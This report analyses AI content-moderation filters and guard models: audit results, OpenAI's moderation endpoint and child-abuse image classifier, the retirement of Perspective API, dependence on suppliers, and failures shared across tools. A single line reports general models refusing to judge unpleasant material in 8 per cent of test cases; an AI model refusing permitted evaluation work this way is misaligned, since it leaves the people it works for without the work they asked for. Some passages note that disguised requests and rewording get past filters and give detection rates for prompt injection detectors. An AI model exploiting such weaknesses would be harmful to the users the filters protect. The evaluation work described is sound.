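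Suppliers could also object that the datasets are old and the labels unreliable. When Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of the apparent misses, they judged 7 to 12 per cent not hateful and were unsure about another 12 to 18 per cent. Even with all such cases removed, Perspective would still miss roughly 70 per cent of the hate in ToxiGen. Old public datasets may also inflate the scores of a supplier that has trained on them. According to the 2024 audit, this may have happened with Amazon.

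The strongest objection is that the products have changed. Hartmann and colleagues finished their tests in August 2024, a month before OpenAI replaced its moderation model, and the Microsoft product they tested is not the one in BELLS-O. Their error rates are best read as a record of how the tools performed at the time. But BELLS-O tested the current OpenAI model on mostly new prompts, and the model still missed a quarter of the clearly harmful ones.

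Some important products are in neither audit. BELLS-O does not include Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails or Google's Model Armor, and Hartmann and colleagues tested different services from those companies. None of the tests covers images, so they also omit OpenAI's separate classifier for child sexual abuse. Suppliers could fill much of this gap by publishing miss and false-alarm rates at their default settings, which OpenAI's data sheet does not include.

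### Whether a specialised tool still beats a general model

An earlier version of BELLS found that simply asking general models whether a request was harmful worked better than using commercial filters. In the new version, Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between the best guard models and the best general models on ordinary moderation. The typical specialised tool was about five times faster, partly because many guard models ran locally and avoided network delays. Among online services alone, the specialised ones were still about three times faster.

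Specialised training helps small models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 89 per cent of harmful prompts, while gpt-oss-20b, the general model it is based on, caught 62 per cent and failed to give a usable verdict on a fifth of all prompts. A larger general model can do at least as well without that training, as gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5 per cent.

General models do better when the task requires more judgement. In SafePyramid, they were far better at following policies with exceptions. They also coped better with requests disguised to evade a filter. Determined attackers can get past every kind of filter in these tests at least some of the time, but the specialised detectors also typically flagged half of the harmless requests with a similar disguise, against 14 per cent for general models. The exception was prompt injection, where PIGuard, a free specialised detector, caught 92 per cent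 of the attacks with almost no false alarms, while the best general model caught 69 per cent. However, the general models were asked whether a text was harmful, not whether it contained an injection, so asking about injection directly might narrow the gap.

With a general model, the wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Longer instructions cut GPT-5.2's accuracy on the BELLS-O prompts from 94 to 86 per cent but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 75 to 85 per cent. General models also sometimes refuse to judge unpleasant material, as GPT-5.5 did in 8 per cent of SafePyramid cases. The labs have released stronger models since these tests, but in BELLS-O, newer or larger models from the same family mostly raised fewer false alarms on disguised requests and rarely caught more of the harmful ones.

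A small guard model is therefore the better choice for a busy application with ordinary categories of harm. A general model is probably worth the extra time when the policy is complicated or there are few messages to check. A developer who needs both can run them in sequence, as OpenAI does internally.

Suppliers have little room to charge for detection alone, because the best guard model in BELLS-O is a free download and a cheap general model does almost as well. At the prices in BELLS-O, gpt-oss-120b could check the traffic of the support chatbot in AWS's example for roughly $0.20 an hour, compared with $0.45 for AWS's own content filters. A company that sells only filters has to compete on speed, convenience and support, while a lab can earn money either way, because a customer who gives up the lab's filter may pay for its general model instead. OpenAI offers a free general model that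 caught 19 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than its free endpoint did, but developers who stay with the endpoint are unlikely to notice the difference.

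## Whether the tools raise protection across the industry

A filter that misses a quarter of harmful prompts is still better than no filter, so disappointing test results don't settle whether these tools make the industry safer. In a letter that US senator Jeanne Shaheen has posted online, OpenAI called its moderation API a tool that anyone can use and argued that wide availability can help developers prevent all types of abuse. That may be right, but developers first have to use the API, and it is much harder to find out whether they do.

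### What counts as a higher baseline

The tools raise the baseline if they make the least protected applications safer than they would otherwise have been. This is different from raising the average or being widely adopted. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each of five invented applications stops.

| Situation | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Applications using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
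| No tool exists | 0 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| C, D and E add it to their own safeguards | 0 | 20 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 56 | 3 |
| Only A and B adopt it | 50 | 55 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 67 | 2 |
| All five rely on it and drop everything else | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 5 |

In an example with five applications, A to E, A and B start with the least protection. If only C, D and E add a safety tool, most applications use it and average protection rises, but A and B are as exposed as before. If only A and B add it, fewer applications use it, but the minimum level of protection rises. If all five rely on the tool alone, the weakest application becomes much better protected, but average protection falls.

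The most important measure depends on the harm. Someone who wants to make abusive images with AI can try several tools and use the one that refuses least, so better protection at E achieves little while A is open. For a chatbot that insults customers by accident, the number of people who use each application matters more.

Some developers don't want protection at all, such as those who sell fake nude pictures of real people. No voluntary tool will reach them. The claim can only be about developers who would accept protection but lack the money, time or expertise to build it, and for them it rests on three premises:

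1. Developers who would otherwise have nothing adopt the tool.
2. The tool works on their traffic.
3. It does not displace something better.

Images of child sexual abuse are the best case for all three. People broadly agree on what the filter should find, and a single image can be harmful without any context. Developers also have almost no way to build their own filter, because possessing the training material is a crime. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says US law also bars companies from testing their models with such material, including simulated material. A small developer therefore has no filter of its own for a supplier's tool to displace.

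### The precedent of PhotoDNA

Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, and donated it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives reports of online abuse. PhotoDNA uses a method called perceptual hash matching to find copies of images that investigators have already identified. It converts each image to black and white, shrinks it to a standard size, divides it into a grid and records how brightness varies across each square. A resized or compressed copy produces nearly the same numbers, whereas an ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely if someone alters one pixel. A company can therefore find such copies by comparing every upload with a list of known images.

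Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in 2011, and hash matching became standard practice on large platforms. Hash matching had advantages that few other safety tools share. NCMEC maintained a list of known images, so companies didn't have to decide what to look for. A match is also strong evidence in itself, so false alarms are rare.

Developers can still get the technology for free. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, offers eligible companies sublicences to PhotoDNA through a programme called Pathways. The software only works with a list of known images, which the developer may have to request separately from NCMEC. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, runs a matching service for small businesses that need something simpler.

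PhotoDNA is good evidence that a free tool from a supplier can become standard among large companies, but much weaker evidence that such a tool raises the baseline across the industry. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or never report. It attributes much of the difficulty with hash matching to scarce documentation and opaque application processes. Some of those providers may have little to report. But US law requires companies to report the abuse they find, not to look for it, so a company with no detection also avoids the work of reporting. More than fifteen years after Microsoft gave PhotoDNA away, it still has not reached many of the developers who matter most to the baseline.

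### OpenAI's image classifier

Hash matching can't recognise an image that nobody has reported before, and generative AI has made new images easy to produce. Classifiers can detect new images because they analyse what an image shows. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier of this kind, describing its training, performance and limits. NCMEC helped train and evaluate the classifier on restricted data from past cases. The classifier also has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated, which can help reviewers decide what to look at first.

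OpenAI compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. The share of correct flags would rise from 10 to about 19 per cent. This is the same finding as OpenAI's other main result, that a flagged image is about twice as likely to be abusive.

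Cutting human reviews by 48% is a real gain for the people who have to look at the images, but it is little evidence that the tool raises baseline protection across the industry. OpenAI already had a classifier, so the improvement reduced its reviewers' work. A developer with no classifier would start detecting some images for the first time, which would add review work. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) also cautions that results on ChatGPT uploads may not carry over to other services.

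Three companies tested the classifier before its release. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models for developers, confirmed that 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells automated content review, found that the classifier caught 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

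Only SafetyKit's figure measures how much the classifier misses. The fal result shows that the classifier's most confident flags are usually right, which is impressive for such rare content, but it doesn't cover abusive images with lower scores. Companies that can check flags and act on them are also not the least protected in the industry. Their results support the second premise for services like their own, but don't show whether it holds for a small application with unusual traffic.

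### Unequal detection

The classifier protects some children much less than others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that it caught about 61.3 per cent of the abusive images in which the child was tagged as Black, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for other racial groups. It therefore missed images of children tagged as Black two and a half to four times as often. ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

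For an application with no detection, catching 61 per cent is still a large improvement, so the gap does not refute the claim about the baseline. But the improvement is smallest for children whom other filters may also fail. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar gaps in competing classifiers but can't check, because no other maker has published such figures. They praise OpenAI for disclosing the problem, but one of them, Camille François, is the founding president of ROOST, which works with OpenAI, so the praise is not fully independent. The detection rates come from OpenAI itself, but they are easier to trust because they reflect badly on the company.

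The lack of figures from other suppliers also makes the third premise hard to test. In September 2025, OpenAI relied on a classifier from Thorn, the child-protection nonprofit, to find new abuse images in uploads. Other developers may be tempted to replace Thorn's product with OpenAI's free one. Thorn sells hash matching, which checks for known images, and a classifier that covers video as well as images, so a developer that switched completely to save money could lose both the check for known images and the video coverage. Whether it would catch more or fewer new images is unknown. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that buyers usually can't tell whether a supplier trained its classifier on real abuse images or on substitutes. A classifier trained on substitutes can miss an image in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not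 explicit.

OpenAI's guide recommends competitors' tools and advises developers with riskier products to consider several layers of detection. A developer who follows that advice would add the new classifier to existing tools instead of replacing them.

### Who can get the classifier

The classifier is free, but a developer has to apply for it, and OpenAI approves only organisations that have a way to review flagged images and report abuse to NCMEC. Those conditions are sensible because a score can't establish that an image is illegal, and a careless developer could accuse an innocent parent or leave a real case unreported. But the conditions also exclude the developers with the least protection, who have no review process and may never have filed a report.

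OpenAI's answer is to connect the classifier to Coop, a free program from ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools). ROOST is a nonprofit that started in February 2025 with backing from philanthropies and from companies including OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. It maintains two main programs, Coop and Osprey, an abuse-investigation rules engine that began at Discord. It also runs a community for people who use open AI models to moderate online services. OpenAI is therefore both a backer of ROOST and a supplier whose tools ROOST promotes.

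Once an image is flagged, Coop queues it for human reviewers, records their decisions, applies automatic rules, handles appeals and sends reports to NCMEC. It already worked with hash matching and Google's classifier. ROOST describes it as the only free tool that offers both review and reporting, and OpenAI's conditions require both. Coop also has a place for a model card beside every outside tool a developer connects, even if the supplier leaves it blank, which puts some pressure on other suppliers to publish one.

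Coop could make a real difference to the first premise, because it removes a cost that PhotoDNA left in place. But it supplies only software, and OpenAI's conditions also call for people. Suppose a small application receives 100,000 images a month, 10 of them abusive, and the classifier finds 8 and wrongly flags 24 others. A reviewer could check all 32 in under an hour, but the developer lacks someone trained to judge the images, support for that person afterwards, and a plan for when an image shows a child in immediate danger. Developers also host Coop themselves, so someone has to keep it running securely.

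The claim that OpenAI's tool will raise baseline protection against child-abuse images is credible but still mostly a forecast. The tool is better than no detection, and it would replace little in-house work. Its effect on the baseline depends on how many developers without detection apply for it, and OpenAI released it less than three weeks ago.

### Ordinary moderation

The case is weaker for filters that check text for hate, violence or illegal advice. Developers can use OpenAI's free endpoint without applying, so the first premise faces fewer obstacles. But a filter adds protection only when it catches something a chatbot's other safeguards miss, and chatbots rarely have no other safeguards. The lab has usually trained the model to refuse many harmful requests, and may also monitor traffic. OpenAI, for example, tells developers when their users try to generate or upload child-abuse material,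 and bans developers who let a persistent pattern continue.

Suppose a model refuses 90 of every 100 harmful requests and a filter catches 74 per cent of harmful prompts, about the rate for OpenAI's endpoint in the BELLS-O audit. If the filter caught the same share of the 10 requests that the model would have answered, it would stop about 7 of them. If those 10 were disguised so well that the filter caught only a fifth, it would stop 2. A developer who uses an open-weight model with its refusals removed would gain far more, as would a forum where people write the messages. General filters probably raise baseline protection most for developers and forums like these, but a lab that ties its filter closely to its own paid models is not targeting them.

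### The missing adoption figures

Suppliers publish prices and accuracy scores, but there seem to be no public figures on how many developers use each filter, let alone how many of them had no protection before. Individual examples don't make up for the missing figures. Runway, which makes AI video tools, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it runs hash matching and a classifier on everything users provide, reviews every flag by hand and filed 516 reports with NCMEC in 2025. A company with that many safeguards was never among the least protected developers, so its example doesn't show whether the tools help those that are.

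Suppliers could answer part of the question from their own logs. OpenAI can see which of its API customers call the moderation endpoint, and could publish the share that call it on most requests. That figure would overstate protection, because an application can request a score and then ignore it. Developers who run a downloaded guard model would not appear in the logs.

The total number of abuse reports is a poor measure too. ROOST warns that reports may rise as more organisations get better tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same. The number of companies filing their first report would be more useful. NCMEC publishes annual counts for each company, so researchers could identify companies with no reports in 2025 and see how many start reporting after OpenAI approves them for the classifier. Comparing these companies with similar ones that never applied would help, though companies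 that apply probably care more about child safety to begin with.

### Emotional dependence on a chatbot

A filter that scores each message separately has almost no way to detect harm that comes from a pattern of use. A lonely person might send a companion chatbot 200 messages a night for three months, and over that time stop seeing friends and sleep badly. In one message they ask whether the chatbot missed them, and it replies affectionately. The filter will rate all 18,000 or so messages as safe, because none of them is hateful, violent or sexual.

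None of the 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation endpoint covers emotional dependence. The self-harm categories might catch a message sent in a crisis, which is valuable, but by then the dependence has already developed. Adding a category or lowering a threshold would not solve the problem, because dependence shows up as a pattern across many messages rather than in any single one.

A guard model with a written policy could do somewhat better. The developer could give it a long stretch of conversation and ask whether the user seems to be withdrawing from other people or whether the chatbot discourages them from leaving. This requires a record across many sessions, a workable definition of dependence and a way to distinguish it from ordinary enthusiasm. The developer's usage logs might be a better guide than any classifier, because they show how long people stay and how often they use the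 chatbot in the middle of the night.

A developer that detects emotional dependence still faces a hard choice about how to respond. Blocking a message makes sense when the message is the problem, but suddenly cutting off a dependent user could make things worse. More promising responses include breaks in long sessions and a chatbot that doesn't plead with people to stay. These product decisions may cost a companion company revenue if it earns more from people who stay longer. Such a developer has little reason to adopt a tool for this purpose, even a good one that is free. The first two premises therefore both fail for emotional dependence.

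### Do developers relax once they have a filter?

A company that makes AI companions could still install a free moderation API and truthfully advertise that it checks every message. If the filter reassured the company's staff and they did less to prevent users from becoming dependent, it would have made the product more dangerous. Economists call this reaction risk compensation. The best-known example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that American drivers offset the benefit of compulsory safety equipment in cars by driving less carefully. Many later researchers have found smaller effects.

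Tsoy's model predicts that developers will cut their own safety work when a lab does more, but there seems to be no published study of whether developers relax other precautions after they install a filter. A small team might, for example, stop reading samples of conversations or postpone a test of its chatbot, on the assumption that the filter will catch anything serious. If that assumption were wrong, the team would probably not find out, because misses rarely come to light.

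A filter can also lead a developer to do more safety work, because it may reveal abuse the developer didn't know about. At invideo AI, for example, flags led to account bans. OpenAI also requires developers to have review and reporting in place before they get access to its child-abuse classifier. The general moderation endpoint has no such requirement, so risk compensation, where developers rely on the filter and do less safety work of their own, is more likely there.

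A randomised trial would settle whether general filters raise protection. Researchers would recruit small developers whose applications have no filter and offer a random half of them a free one, with an engineer to install it. Outside testers would send every application the same harmful requests before the offer and six months later, covering categories both inside and outside the filter's scope. The researchers would also record other precautions, such as hours of human review and limits on new accounts.

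If applications differ in how much they stop by about 30 percentage points (one standard deviation), the trial would need roughly 150 developers in each group to reliably detect an average difference of 10 points. If only half of those offered the filter installed it, the difference would shrink to 5 points and the trial would need about 600 developers in each group. Studying the weakest applications separately would require even more. A supplier with hundreds of thousands of customers could easily run a trial of this size, but an academic team would struggle to do so without a supplier's help.

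Comparing the two groups on requests the filter covers would show how much protection it adds. The results for the applications that did worst before the offer would show whether the baseline had risen. Requests the filter doesn't cover would test for risk compensation. The filter can't affect those directly, so if the developers who received it let more of them through than the other group did, the most likely explanation would be that they had become less careful.

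## Dependence on a tool that its supplier can change or withdraw

A filter protects an application only while its supplier keeps it running. A developer depends on a filter when the filter would be hard to replace and the supplier can change or withdraw it without the developer's consent.

Many regular users of a tool don't depend on it in this sense. A shop that only blocks whatever OpenAI's endpoint flags could move to another free filter in an afternoon. A developer who has signed a three-year contract for a paid filter can't leave cheaply, but the contract also obliges the supplier to keep providing it. A company that has built all its moderation around a downloaded guard model would struggle to replace it, but nobody can take the copy away.

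The fee for a new filter is often the smallest part of the cost of replacing an old one. At AWS's current price, a forum with 10,000 short comments a day would pay about $550 a year. Choosing new thresholds costs more in staff time. If 1 per cent of messages are harmful, finding 300 harmful examples to test the thresholds on means reading about 30,000 messages, which takes 250 hours at 30 seconds each. A developer that switches before the supplier withdraws the old filter needs much less time, because it can search the messages that filter flags. If 15 per cent of the flags are right, reading 2,000 of them yields 300 examples in about 17 hours, although these will include nothing that the old filter missed.

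### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, has been free since 2017. By February 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day, according to a Jigsaw press release (2021). The New York Times used it to sort comments for human moderators and opened about a third more articles to comments. The Portuguese publisher Cofina reported 60 per cent less human moderation, and the gaming platform FACEIT reported 20 per cent fewer toxic messages. Jigsaw presumably picked its most satisfied customers as examples, but the tool was clearly useful to them.

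In January 2026, Jigsaw emailed users of Perspective API to say that the service would end after 2026, which gave them about a year to leave. The GitHub user qixils (2026) posted a copy of the email in *Add Perspective API*. In it, Jigsaw said it had thousands of partners. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users and requests for higher quotas in February, and it offers no direct help with migration. It says it is ending the service because AI has advanced and there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

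Dependence on Perspective extends to forums that use it through other software. The forum software Discourse has a plugin that sends posts to Perspective, and its guide suggests warning the author at a score of about 0.85 and alerting moderators above 0.9. Those thresholds don't carry over to other classifiers. In the plugin's support thread, Discourse staff recommend a newer feature that uses a general language model for the same job. One forum owner, who had no toxicity tool besides Perspective, had found Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate and was advised to try a newer Gemini Flash, which would replace one Google product with another.

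### How it became the standard in research

Researchers depended on Perspective more heavily than most forums did. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it, 18 of which were critiques. Of the remaining 223 papers, 83 tested Perspective or compared it with other systems. The other 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 50 to measure toxicity in online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to evaluate such models.

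There were sensible reasons to adopt Perspective. It arrived as online abuse was becoming a political issue and Germany was passing a law that made platforms remove clearly illegal content. It cost nothing, responded in a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Jigsaw published more documentation than most commercial suppliers and responded to researchers' criticism. Jigsaw also benefited from Google's reputation and had developed the tool out of a collaboration with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia.

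Perspective then spread through a network effect. Once well-known benchmarks used it, researchers who wanted comparable results had to use it too, and each new paper gave the next researcher another reason to do so. The first users could have switched tools easily, but ten years later switching means giving up comparison with a large body of earlier work. Researchers could become dependent without deciding to, and the tool's quality had little to do with it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective became the standard without anyone validating it for that role.

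### What unannounced retraining did

Any toxicity classifier needs retraining because slurs and coded language change, and Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time. But it didn't let users stay on an old version, and it said it could not announce every update.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how Perspective's toxicity scores changed over time in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 text openings that researchers use to test whether a language model continues them in a toxic way. The set's creators had scored the openings with Perspective by September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same openings in February 2023, again with a threshold of 0.5, and the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49 per cent reduction, although those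 two counts give 46 per cent. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

The researchers then rescored HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ranked 37 language models. HELM had scored each model's output once, when the model was added, and kept the result. After rescoring, the main toxicity figure changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. Its text-davinci-002 kept the same figure, 0.101, but dropped three places because other models' figures had improved. HELM was only about six months old at the time. The researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models ranked among the least toxic before and after, so their employer had little to gain from the finding.

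Other properties of the tool were hidden from users. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult at the end of a long comment did not affect the score. This limit was missing from the published documentation. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Outsiders could measure that gap but not trace its cause, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training data or how.

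### When one tool filters the data and grades the result

Developers of language models often remove toxic text before training. Google and DeepMind both reported using Perspective for this. If researchers then use Perspective to test the finished model, the tool's mistakes become almost impossible to see.

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 harmless texts, 1,000 of them in African-American English, and the tool wrongly flags 20 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. It raises 380 false alarms, 200 on texts in African-American English and 180 on the others. A developer trains one model on everything and another on only the texts that pass the filter. If each model writes exactly like its training data, the tool will rate 3.8 per cent of the first model's output as toxic and none of the second's. The second model appears much safer, although neither has written anything harmful.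 The real difference is that the second model was trained on a fifth less African-American English, and removing those texts improved its toxicity score.

The figures are invented, and real models don't copy their training data so exactly, but several research groups have found that Perspective over-flags this dialect. Hartmann and colleagues describe a second loop, in which researchers trained new classifiers on Perspective's scores and then judged them by how well they agreed with Perspective. Human labels would break both loops, but they are expensive, which explains why so many researchers used a free API instead.

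### Changing scores in today's tools

Like Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, easy to use and controlled by one company. OpenAI warns developers that policies built on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. For example, if a forum flags messages that score 0.8 or more, OpenAI could release a new model that ranks messages in the same order but scores the riskier ones 0.1 lower. The forum would then miss messages that used to score from 0.8 to just under 0.9, unless it lowered its threshold.

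| Old score | New score | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 0.8 or more | 100 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 100 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 150 |
| Below 0.7 | Below 0.6 | 9,650 |

The old model flags 200 messages, or 2 per cent, and the new one flags 100. The new model is no worse at telling harmful messages from harmless ones, and lowering the threshold to 0.7 would restore the old result exactly. But the developer has to notice the change first, and a drop in flags could equally mean that users are behaving better. If scores had risen by 0.1 instead, the forum would flag 350 messages and its moderators would have 75 per cent more messages to review.

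OpenAI promised in 2024 that scores would be much more consistent across future moderation models. It has not released a new one since, so nobody has been able to check. Even if scores were perfectly calibrated, the share of messages above a fixed threshold could still change with a new model, because a more accurate model gives more scores near 0 or 1.

OpenAI offers one protection that Perspective lacked. Developers using its moderation endpoint can request either omni-moderation-latest, whose underlying model can change, or the version dated 26 September 2024, which stays fixed until OpenAI withdraws it. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the endpoint as if it offered only the first option.

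OpenAI has withdrawn fixed versions before. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that in April 2025 the company gave six months' notice that it would withdraw its previous text classifier. On 27 October it removed the numbered version of the classifier along with the names labelled "latest" and "stable". Every developer still using the classifier had to move to a model with different categories and differently calibrated scores.

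OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. Jigsaw gave about a year's notice. OpenAI has announced no end date for its current moderation model, which it built on GPT-4o, but it will withdraw two versions of GPT-4o from its API in January 2027. The moderation model can remain available after that, though the withdrawal gives OpenAI another reason to replace it.

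Suppliers can also withdraw testing tools. OpenAI's Evals service, which developers used to test their applications, shut down on 30 November 2026. OpenAI directs users to Promptfoo, the testing company it agreed in March to buy, so developers who follow the advice will still rely on OpenAI.

### Filters that come with the model

Microsoft assigns a default set of controls to each model on its Azure cloud, so developers get a filter without choosing to adopt one. An agent inherits its model's controls unless the developer assigns others. When content exceeds the threshold in any category, Microsoft blocks the request and returns an error.

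All customers can adjust the severity thresholds, but only customers managed by a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply to turn a filter partly or fully off. In December 2025, Microsoft said that it was not possible to become a managed customer.

Andy Bell, whose start-up handles sensitive material, ran into this rule in spring 2026. In *Azure OpenAI API*, Bell (2026) describes setting the filters to block only high-risk content and still having a prompt blocked, even after removing anything a reader might misconstrue. Microsoft rejected the start-up's application with the single word "Unmanaged" and said it was not accepting applications for managed status. The start-up had spent a year building its product. This is one customer's account, and any public reply from Microsoft might add to it, but the refusal is consistent with the published rules.

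Both conditions for dependence hold here: the start-up can't replace the filter without moving its application to another host, and Microsoft alone decides who gets an exemption. Microsoft has a good reason to restrict exemptions, since anyone planning to generate abusive content would ask for one. But having an account manager is a poor measure of need. A small crisis-support service has a better reason to discuss self-harm than a large retailer does, but the retailer is more likely to qualify.

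### Fixed versions, open weights and common interfaces

Using a dated version of the model is the cheapest remedy. It prevents unannounced changes and gives the developer time to compare the old model with its replacement. But the developer misses improvements, such as recognition of new slang, so it suits developers who review the choice every few months.

Developers can detect drift themselves by rescoring the same texts over time, because if the scores change, the model has changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A forum could rescore the same 500 old messages every week, which is well within the free limits of OpenAI's endpoint.

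A developer who downloads a model with open weights can keep running it even if the supplier changes or withdraws it. A company that rents the same model from a host has less protection, because the host can drop it. The model also needs maintenance, and few small developers can retrain it themselves if the supplier stops. If a guard model reads a written policy, the developer also needs to keep dated copies of that policy, since editing one sentence can change the verdicts as much as switching models would. An open alternative can still carry over the original supplier's judgments. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Jigsaw's Perspective, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It also covers only seven languages.

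A common interface makes the code easier to change. Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* presents a free program that gives different guard models the same commands and output format, so a developer can try another by changing the model name in the code. The program has since added support for OpenAI's moderation endpoint. According to *OpenAI Moderation*, the program takes the highest of the endpoint's 13 category scores and rejects a message if OpenAI flags it or if that score exceeds the threshold.

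This saves programming time, but developers still have the harder work of adjusting thresholds and matching categories. A threshold of 0.5 can be strict for one model and lax for another. If a developer switched from OpenAI's 13 categories to Microsoft's four, the application would still run without an error but would no longer have a category for illegal advice. Mozilla.ai acknowledges that a tool's taxonomy may not match what a company needs. Someone also has to maintain the interface itself. Mozilla.ai's manual still lists one of the OpenAI models that disappeared in October 2025.

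### Shared infrastructure

Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to build and govern a replacement themselves. They set out five technical and five governance requirements.

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed version, which others can cite, for every model, dataset and measure |
| Validity | A clear statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
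| Context | Scores that take account of the speaker, the target and earlier messages |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Languages | Separate tests and results for each language |
| Independence | Open-source code, no controlling vendor, and separation from the systems under test |
| Transparency | Weights, training data and labelling instructions open to audit |
| Legitimacy | A definition written with affected communities, with their disagreements on record |
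| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published findings and fixes |
| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions, so that one departure does not end the service |

They say no available classifier meets even the first two requirements together. They acknowledge that the list reflects what researchers need. A shop rarely has to reproduce a result from five years ago, but it does need warning of changes and enough funding behind the tool to keep it running. Some requirements also conflict. Scoring a message in context means collecting more personal data about the people involved, which makes it harder to open everything to audit.

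Transferring a tool to a neutral organization has worked at least once. In 2022 Meta handed Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models that it had started, to the industry consortium MLCommons instead of closing it. Funding is the greater difficulty. Research grants end long before a classifier stops needing maintenance, and Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what their proposal would cost or know of a lasting way to fund it. They ask three academic associations to set up a permanent working group with its own funding, which seems a reasonable first step but leaves open who would pay. Even under neutral control, a tool that everyone used would also spread the same errors to all its users.

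In the meantime, they have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but not to score new texts.

### Whether dependence is a fair price

A small forum could not have built Perspective, which Jigsaw trained on 38 million records. Filtering 10,000 comments a day for nine years would cost a forum about $5,000 at AWS's current price, and Perspective was free. The forum then had a year to stop using it. If switching takes a few days' work, the owner has benefited overall, and refusing the tool in 2017 for fear of losing it in 2026 would have been a mistake. Jigsaw's claim that demand has fallen is also plausible, because cheap general models now detect harmful content well.

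This reply works well for developers who used the tool for convenience and could replace it. It works less well for researchers, because no substitute can reproduce the scores their comparisons relied on. It also doesn't address the people whose harmless comments Perspective blocked, who had no say in the arrangement. And because Google offered the tool for free, there was little reason to fund an independent one, which partly explains the lack of alternatives in 2026.

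The burden of adapting to a supplier's decisions is also easier to call fair when the buyer knows about it in advance. Suppliers could state from the start how much notice they will give of changes or withdrawal, run old and new versions side by side for a few months, and publish a table that converts old thresholds into new ones. None of this would cost much compared with running the service. When a supplier retires a filter, it could also release the model. Jigsaw's 2021 press release described Perspective as open source, yet Hartmann and colleagues had to ask the company for the model versions and labelling guidelines, which they hope to get before the service closes on 31 December.

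## Shared tools and shared failures

Handing a filter to a neutral organisation, or downloading a copy, protects developers from a supplier's decisions but not from the filter's mistakes. If a thousand developers run the same guard model with the same settings, a harmful message that gets past one copy will also get past the others. Applications that use the same or closely related tools form a monoculture, and they fail on the same cases.

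The thousand developers have a monoculture, but they are not dependent on a supplier, because nobody can take their copies away. If each of them instead relied on a different supplier and could not easily leave, they would be dependent without having a monoculture.

### Ten applications and one message

Suppose someone sends the same harmful message to ten applications, and each application's filter misses 5 per cent of harmful messages. If the filters err independently, the chance that all ten stop the message is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one lets it through is about 40 per cent. If all ten applications share one filter, either they all stop the message or none does. The middle row of the table assumes that half of each filter's misses are shared by all ten filters and the rest are independent.

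| Filters | At least one lets it through | All ten let it through | Average number that let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion | 0.5 |
| Half of misses in common | 25% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| One shared filter | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |

Sharing a filter makes misses happen together but doesn't change their average number. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one answer, so a shared filter cuts their chance of success from 40 to 5 per cent. The benefit is smaller if they can keep rewording the request, because a wording that works once will work on every system that uses the filter.

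Sharing a safety tool makes things worse when the serious harm comes from every application failing together. The target of a harassment campaign can almost always find a forum that detects the abuse if forums use independent filters, but not if they all use a filter that misses it.

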